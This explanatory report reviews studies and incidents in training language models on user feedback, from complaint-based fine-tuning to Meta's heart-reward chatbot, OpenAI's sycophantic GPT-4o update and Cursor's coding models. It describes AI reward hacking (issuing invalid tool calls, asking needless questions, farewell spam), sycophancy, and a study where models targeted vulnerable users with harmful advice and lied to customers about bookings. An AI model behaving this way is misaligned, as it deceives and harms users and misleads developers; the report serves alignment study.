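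One possible reason is that the training pairs the improved answer with the original request. If someone asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label, the model learns to add labels without being asked. That helps when requests are vague, but WildBench's questions tend to be explicit, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

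The quality of the user's request may also affect how useful a complaint is for training. In the Arena log, prompts that led to complaints scored slightly lower for quality than prompts chosen at random, but WildChat showed no such difference. The Arena result suggests that some complaints probably clarify an unclear request rather than correct a bad answer. The study didn't test whether complaints that follow well-written prompts make better training data.

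Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the complaints are useful and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. They first created faults they could check by having software damage good answers to 500 hard prompts, each in four ways. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account. A model then revised the damaged answer with or without a simulated complaint, and another model checked whether the fault was gone. The table gives the share of faults fixed, with the two middle rows based on a smaller sample.

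| Content of the complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The feedback "Something is wrong" contains about as much information as a thumbs-down. For both models, it produced roughly a third of the improvement that full instructions did. The rest came from words that identified where the fault was or how to fix it, which a thumbs-down can't convey.

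The pattern held for 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini fixed the user's stated problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and in 70% without it. For Qwen, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better overall. In the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when Gemini had written both, and 54% of the time when Qwen had. Otherwise it chose the other revision or called a tie.

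The researchers suspect that a model has trouble recognising a repair it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions of the damaged answers. It picked the repaired answer 88% of the time when it had fixed the same fault unaided, but 72% when it had needed the complaint to fix it. AI judges also seem to favour revisions that improve the style. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore discard the complaints that contain the most new information.

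The evidence from real conversations has two weaknesses. First, much of the feedback applies only to the user who gave it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Software classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applicable to other people with the same question, and the study used only those.

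The other weakness is the check used to decide whether a revision fixed the fault. People and the checking model agreed well on damaged answers (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement), but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24, from 63 examples). The 89% and the 34% both depend on this check. It also measures whether a revision did what the user asked, so it favours a model that has read the complaint, even when the complaint is mistaken.

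In their reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such repairs improves answers to other people's questions. The reply includes no training, so it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' result. A biased judge can't easily explain that result either, because they used GPT-4 with the same instructions on both benchmarks, and it usually gave the models trained on complaints higher marks on one and lower marks on the other. Training a model on complaints and then testing it on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must run, could settle the matter.

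### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Both studies had a model write a new answer, which can change things the user never complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by having the model reconsider its old answer one token at a time. They call the method self-distillation, because the model learns from its own judgment in hindsight. It works as follows:

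1. Take a conversation, the model's answer, and the user's next message.
2. Give the model the conversation again with the user's next message added as a hint.
3. Without writing anything new, calculate how probable each token of the old answer is with the hint and without it.
4. Train the model, which won't have the hint in future, to make a token more likely if the hint raised its probability and less likely if the hint lowered it.

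The training signal for each token is

signal = log(probability with the hint / probability without the hint)

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 50% at first and 5% with the hint. Its signal is log(0.1), or −2.3, so training makes it much less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 80% to 84%, its signal is only +0.05, and it hardly changes. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

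The method doesn't need software to find the complaints first. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic question, the hint barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. In the examples Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, the signals were close to zero after most changes of subject, though a few were slightly positive.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The table gives scores before and after training. Arena-Hard's hard prompts cover mathematics and coding.

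| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

The smallest model gained most on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues think small models are less reliable at working out what a follow-up message implies about the earlier answer. When they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 rather than 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly below its starting point.

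IFEval is the better test here because a program, rather than an AI judge, can check whether an answer followed its instructions. All four models improved on it, but the largest gain, 1.3 points, is only about seven more correct answers out of 541, and the smallest is about one. The results suggest that a model can learn something from ordinary conversations without much harm, but they don't show a large improvement in following instructions.

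The method also relies on users being correct and well-intentioned. If someone insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model tends to give in, the hint will make "Canberra" less probable and training will weaken a correct answer. If someone keeps pressing after a refusal, the hint may make the refusal less probable, just as praise would reward a model for complying when it should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell harmless signals from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the hint, so that the model weighs the user's message against them.

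### Separating corrections from tastes and new requests

Developers can train a model to adapt to each user's reasonable preferences, such as wanting vegan recipes. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried this with a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The method first summarises each user's past conversations into a short description of what they like. When the user has complained about an answer, the model rewrites it to address the complaint, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite. When there is no complaint, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model uses the description to pick the best and worst for training.

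An AI judge imitating each user's preferences compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting 8-billion-parameter model won 32.5% of the comparisons, and training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%. However, a version that rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't involve individual users, the complaints added about one point.

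The method also depends heavily on filtering, which uses reward models to discard rewrites that score lower than the original answer, along with other poor examples. Without any filtering, the gains shrank from about 20 points to about 3. Jin and colleagues conclude that conversations are too noisy to use raw. But, like filtering by agreement, filtering with reward models may also remove legitimate wishes that few people share.

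Part of the noise came from the study itself. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers in the log with new ones from their own model but kept the users' messages. A user's complaint about a missing date could therefore follow an answer that included the date. Real products don't have this problem, because users reply to the answer they received.

A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. For example, a user who asked for a short explanation of a scientific idea and got a long one with a mistake in it might reply with a correction, a reminder to keep it short, a request for a comparison with cooking, and a request for a poem about something else. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits such messages into parts and sorts each part by whether an answer could fully satisfy the original request without addressing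 it.

| Part of the message | Could a good answer leave it out? | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The correction and the length limit | No | To do this by default |
| The comparison with cooking | Yes | To consider it where it suits the question |
| The poem | It isn't about the original request | Nothing |

Li and colleagues used a model to sort the parts of feedback messages from real conversations. It put 19% of the parts in the first group, 43% in the second and 38% in the third. Training on whole messages would therefore treat many statements of taste and changes of subject as corrections.

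Their method, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns the corrections by self-distillation, so they affect every answer. The other reads the finished answer and either leaves it alone or proposes an optional change. On two benchmarks, this second add-on changed only about one answer in eight. When the researchers instead taught corrections and optional changes together, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% on IFEval rather than 69.7%. When they trained the second add-on only on answers that needed a change, the score fell to 57.6%, apparently because it kept changing answers that were already right.

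With feedback from real users, the corrections alone, which should apply to everyone, raised the IFEval score by a modest 1.4 points. The optional changes added another 2.4. The second add-on has no information about the individual user. It learns which extras people tend to want with a given kind of question, so someone with unusual tastes will still have to ask for what they want.

Li and colleagues also found that simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, and clear about both the problem and what to do. A developer should therefore give less weight to results from simulated users, including RLHI's gains in mathematics, where software played a user who points to the faulty step in a solution.

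### Errors that nobody complains about

Written feedback is more useful to a model than clicks because it shows what to change, but users can only describe the problems they notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong, and the user's reaction made the failure plainly visible in only 12%. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer, and others had received a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

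These figures probably overstate the problem. The most common type of failure was an abrupt end to the conversation, but people also leave abruptly when they have what they came for. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an open sign fell to 50%, which is still far too high for a developer to assume that a conversation succeeded because the user didn't complain.

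Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.4. The newer models failed less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The second finding was nearly guaranteed, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

Users can approve of a failure they can't detect, and reading their reactions more accurately doesn't solve this. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the tasks that simulated users seemed happy with. In one test, the users were customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the model had done what they asked. The software interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the model.

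The results were better in a shopping test where users knew whether they had got the right product. An early version of the software classified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five training runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks. The benefit had faded by day 60 because there were so few clear verdicts to learn from.

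Training on complaints can also make a model look more improved than it is. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones in 1,000 answers, and users complain about half of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones, for a total of 32 complaints. If training then removes half of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, complaints fall to 17, a drop of 47%, while errors fall from 100 to 70, a drop of 30%. More than half of the remaining errors are subtle. To find the subtle errors, the developer has to check a random sample of the answers nobody complained about.

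## Training a live product to win approval

Training a model to avoid complaints makes them a worse guide to its errors, and training it to win approval makes approval less reliable too. Ratings that rank a model's current answers well can still be bad to maximise.

Suppose each answer contains some amount of substance, s, and some amount of flattery, f. Flattery pleases people but makes the answer less useful to them:

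approval = s + f/2

usefulness = s − f/2

The substance of the model's current answers varies widely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while flattery has a standard deviation of only 3 and is uncorrelated with substance. Approval and usefulness therefore have a correlation of 0.96, and a developer who compared them would think approval an excellent measure of usefulness. But flattery is much easier to increase than substance. If training adds 20 points of flattery to every answer and leaves the substance unchanged, average approval rises by 10 points and average usefulness falls by 10.

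This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Repeating the comparison after training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correlation among the new answers is still 0.96. The developer has to compare the new answers with the old ones, using a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on approval.

### Meta's training on hearts

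Meta ran into this problem when it trained its chatbot to earn hearts. Han and colleagues built a reward model from a million of the chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart in real use, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data. The reward model took up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the answer as input, and estimated the chance that the answer would get a heart.

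They first tested the reward model on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. Each version's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real people used that version.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from recruited raters. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. They tested the versions live on randomly assigned users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

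| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The margin of error on the 9.7% runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The version that achieved the 28% gain lost a good deal of helpfulness by Han and colleagues' own measure, although they describe the gain of up to 28% as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety".

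The model learned to say farewell because people often leave a heart as they end a chat, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. When hearts were given the heavier weight, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

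However, the farewells account for little of the gain. If an answer with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such answers from 0.7% to 2.8% would lift the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, since answer length hardly changed. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may well want cheerfulness. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

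A more accurate reward model wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the existing one correctly predicted that the new versions would earn more hearts. The mistake was to assume that more hearts meant better conversations. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That correlation was also measured before the training, and ending conversations early seems unlikely to keep people using the chatbot.

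Han and colleagues mixed the rewards for hearts and helpfulness, so enough charm could make up for an unhelpful answer. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, which would prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

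The update's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, OpenAI's usual comparison of the old and new models on a small group of users. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI is more certain about what it did than about why the model changed.

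| Claim | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Fact |
| Some expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI released it anyway | Fact |
| No test required for release measured sycophancy | Fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the flattery | "Early assessment" |
| They weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check | Belief |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
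| ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Such changes can still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose, for example, that the main reward deducts 9 points from a flattering answer and each of three training changes adds 4. With one change, the answer still loses 5 points, and with two it loses 1. With all three it gains 3, so training begins to favour flattery.

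*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a firmer diagnosis. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update's ingredients and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings are therefore a likely cause, but neither OpenAI nor the *Times* reports the direct test, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward and see whether the flattery disappeared.

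According to the investigation, engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for the A/B test. The winner, known internally as HH, got better reactions and brought more people back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. People complained as soon as HH was released. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

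People in the test may have liked a model that the public mocked because a single compliment is pleasant, while the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations or when people compare the model's compliments online. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. A daily return rate can't show which group was right, because people may come back to a model that helps them or to one that flatters them.

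The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic, which included the restored version from March. That version came before the reward added in April, so the reward can't explain its sycophancy.

Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o had been learning from users' preferences for some time. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe this training in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reproduces at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training were hardly better at science or reasoning, but one did far better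 than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on Arena. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

Choosing updates by A/B test can also push a model towards approval, even if nobody trains it on ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares the practice to reinforcement learning, because the developer keeps changes that raise the chosen metric and drops the rest. The comparison is fair, but A/B testing exerts much weaker pressure because it involves far fewer updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Meta's training on hearts ran for some 10,000 steps. An A/B test also only selects from a handful of candidates, so the chosen model can't be more flattering than the most flattering candidate.

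### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

OpenAI has added checks on flattery but still trains on users' reactions. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. This penalizes flattery but also makes the score a training target, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model doesn't flatter users than it would be if OpenAI had used the score only for testing.

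GPT-5 also included a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router is continuously trained on live signals, including which answers people prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Training on approval seems less risky here because the router only chooses between models and doesn't write the answers.

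After many people found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back. In December 2025, with Google gaining ground, Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said the company should top Arena's ranking. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and balances feedback with expert review. It hasn't published how much weight it gives each, so outsiders can't check. GPT-4o remained available until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, as Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

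One change in 2026 addresses another weakness of A/B tests, that they measure only how people react. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with users' identities removed, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and used software to label the results, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card. It did the same for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was checking for safety problems such as disallowed content, not flattery in particular, but the method would also work for flattery.

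### Cursor's coding models

A programmer can run the code that a model writes, so approval ought to be harder to win by charm. Cursor's first model to learn from live use, Tab, suggests the next edit while someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p,

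expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer. This useful improvement came largely from withholding suggestions that programmers were likely to reject.

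The same escape route caused trouble in Composer, a Cursor model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the shorter wait may itself have made people less dissatisfied.

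To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call, which has to follow a set format. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, trying has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

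Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so asking for clarification was safer than a risky edit. Some questions are helpful, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

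Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes such cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people with work to finish will object. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less so for code with a hidden security flaw, which could stay in a codebase for months while counting as a success.

Cursor's examples don't give the argument much support. The company found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found the broken calls. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, but in both examples the reward had failed to capture what users wanted. The account also comes from the product's developer and can include only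 the hacks that Cursor discovered.

The clear advantage of the short cycle is that Cursor can train each update on reactions to the version people have just been using, rather than on old ratings of a model that behaved differently. Newer reactions probably wouldn't have eliminated Meta's farewells, since people really did leave hearts on them. A short cycle also leaves less time for doubts. About four days passed between the start of OpenAI's rollout and its decision to withdraw the update, enough time for a five-hour cycle to produce 19 new versions.

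### Singling out the people who reward harm

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because almost everyone received it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case that would be harder to notice, in which a model behaves badly only with the few people who reward it. A language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers. They repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

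In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as to take drugs or steal. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Such a small group can have this effect because the model can give different users different answers. Suppose 2 users in 100 give encouragement a thumbs-up and sound advice a thumbs-down, while the other 98 do the opposite. If every user must get the same answer, sound advice does best, with 98% approval. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise approval to 100% by encouraging the 2 users who prefer it, and an A/B test would count that change as an improvement.

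The descriptions of users who rewarded encouragement suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained model gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical apart from these traits. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the groups.

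Mixing standard safety data into the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the total. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one setting it made the problem subtler. A booking assistant had learned to tell customers that their bookings had gone through, although its booking tool always failed. The filter removed the lies it detected but left evasions among the best-rated answers, so the assistant stopped lying and began to talk customers out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

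Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly detected the change. With 2% of users rewarding harm, the scores were no different from those before training. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful advice in the therapy setting continued. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could miss similar behavior if they don't include the kinds of users a model has learned to single out. Rerunning real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, is more likely to include them, provided the sample is large enough and keeps the context the model would see.

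These experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeting without anyone intending it. The researchers also found harmful behaviour after the same kind of training in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to one model. But the experiments can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harm, and those users did so far more reliably than real people would. Every simulated conversation could also supply a rating, while real users rate only a few percent of theirs. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, the one in which people who follow harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the chatbot highly.

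They reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to give such ratings. Such a minority probably exists, given the evidence that people rate flattery highly. It is less certain that a real product would receive enough ratings from them, with clear enough clues, for training to pick out the pattern among millions of other conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This would be about 560,000 people, but the share is nearly 30 times smaller than the 2% in the experiment. The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases are a reason to look for targeting, but they don't show that ChatGPT had learned to treat these people differently.

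### Tuning a model for public votes

Developers can also over-optimise for votes on a public site without anyone rigging them. For example, Meta's launch announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

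Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. They show the style that Findeis and colleagues found, along with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes. The votes were sincere, but they were for a different model from the one people could download. When Arena scored the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

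Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. A developer could test many versions, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the rankings of companies that do it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with those companies on Arena.

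Part of the inflation is luck. If N equally good models each get a score with some random error, then

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

where c is about 0.6 for two models, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so two identical models would typically differ by around 12 points, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

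Arena makes the same point in its reply and objects to the paper's simulation of larger gains. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena says these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the models would vary. It calculates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. The same formula gives about 10 points for Meta's 27 versions. Arena adds that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive, that any developer may test several versions, and that it publishes scores only for released models.

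Arena is probably right that luck is a small and temporary problem, but new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences in how much voters like each version. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be luck too. If the true appeal of the versions a company tests varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above their average, and further votes will confirm that lead.

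Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The votes do help if voters prefer the winner because it is more accurate. But if they prefer it because it uses more headings and emoticons, the developer has selected for style, much as OpenAI selected HH for its effect on returning users.

Training on Arena's data can make a model better at Arena-style prompts without helping it much on other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that the model would rise in the real ranking. That objection is fair as far as rankings are concerned, but the experiment still gives developers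 reason for caution, because the model improved little on other tasks.

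## Testing a feedback stream before and during use

Whether a set of ratings is good enough depends on what the developer plans to do with it. The table lists four uses, from least to most demanding.

| Use | What has to be true of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Finding faults | Some complaints are right, and someone checks them |
| Comparing models | Any bias affects the models equally |
| Choosing prompts to train on | It covers the subjects users ask about, and other judges score the new answers |
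| Serving as a reward | Higher-scoring answers really are better, including kinds of answer nobody has rated yet |

Even if nine in ten thumbs-down ratings are mistaken, the tenth can lead an engineer to a broken feature, because the engineer investigates before changing anything. But training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, without anyone investigating each score.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained software to predict when users would give a thumbs-up, but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, the most demanding use of feedback. People often skipped the button when the model asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the software gave wordy answers higher scores than questions. The share of positive ratings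 also differed between activities, so the software could score a reply on whether it was romantic role-play rather than on its quality. Meta used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for training, which is safer than a direct reward because ranking can only choose among answers that a model has already written.

A developer can use feedback to find faults straight away. Comparing models requires ratings from a random sample of users, and choosing prompts requires a trial training run as well. Before using ratings as a reward, the developer should also check them against expert judgments and later outcomes.

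### Asking a random sample

The developer picks users at random, including people who never click, and asks them the same question that volunteers answer. This should happen after they have had a chance to rate the answer unprompted. If 3% of the satisfied people and 9% of the dissatisfied people in the sample had already clicked, those figures estimate the two groups' response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan needed outside knowledge of this kind to correct volunteered ratings by reweighting.

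Suppose a developer is choosing between two writing styles, and style A wins 58% of the volunteers' votes. The developer asks 5,000 random users, and 2,000 answer. Of these, 1,020 prefer A, or 51%, with a standard error of

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 2,000) = 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. If there are many volunteers, the seven-point gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. Volunteers really do like A more than people who answer when asked. The gap would also matter in training. A reward model would learn a score difference of 0.32 from the volunteers' votes, eight times the 0.04 it would learn from the sample.

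However, 3,000 people didn't answer. If none of them prefer A, its share among all 5,000 is 20%, and if all of them do, it is 80%. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which deals with the same problem in poverty statistics, describes such worst-case limits as what can be learned from the data alone. The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of the people didn't answer. Asking another 50,000 people wouldn't narrow it if the response rate stayed the same.

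The way to narrow it is to pursue some of the people who stayed silent. Medical researchers do this when patients' outcomes are missing, for example by telephoning a subsample of those patients, and *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) calls the method double sampling. The developer could pick 500 of the 3,000 at random and send them reminders and a small payment. Suppose 400 then answer, and 180 of them prefer A. Depending on the remaining 100, A's share among the 500 is between 36% and 56%. For all 5,000 people, this gives

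lowest share = 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 36% = 42%

highest share = 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 56% = 54%

Sampling error adds about three points at each end, widening the range to roughly 39% to 57%. That range barely excludes the volunteers' 58%, but it doesn't show which style most users prefer. The developer can still read the volunteers' complaints about style B, but shouldn't reward style A based on their votes.

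If the volunteers and the sample had agreed, the developer could have used the volunteers' votes to compare these styles. The developer would still need to repeat the check on several pairs of models before relying on the votes more widely, since volunteers may share most users' taste in headings but not in jokes.

### Checking with experts and waiting for results

Experts should judge a sample of liked, disliked and unrated answers without knowing which model wrote them or how users rated them. Suppose they find factual errors in 12% of the liked answers and 13% of the disliked ones. The ratings then contain almost no information about accuracy, although they may be a good guide to tone. The developer could use them for tone and train accuracy with a separate reward. If the figures were 4% and 30%, the ratings would also be useful evidence of accuracy.

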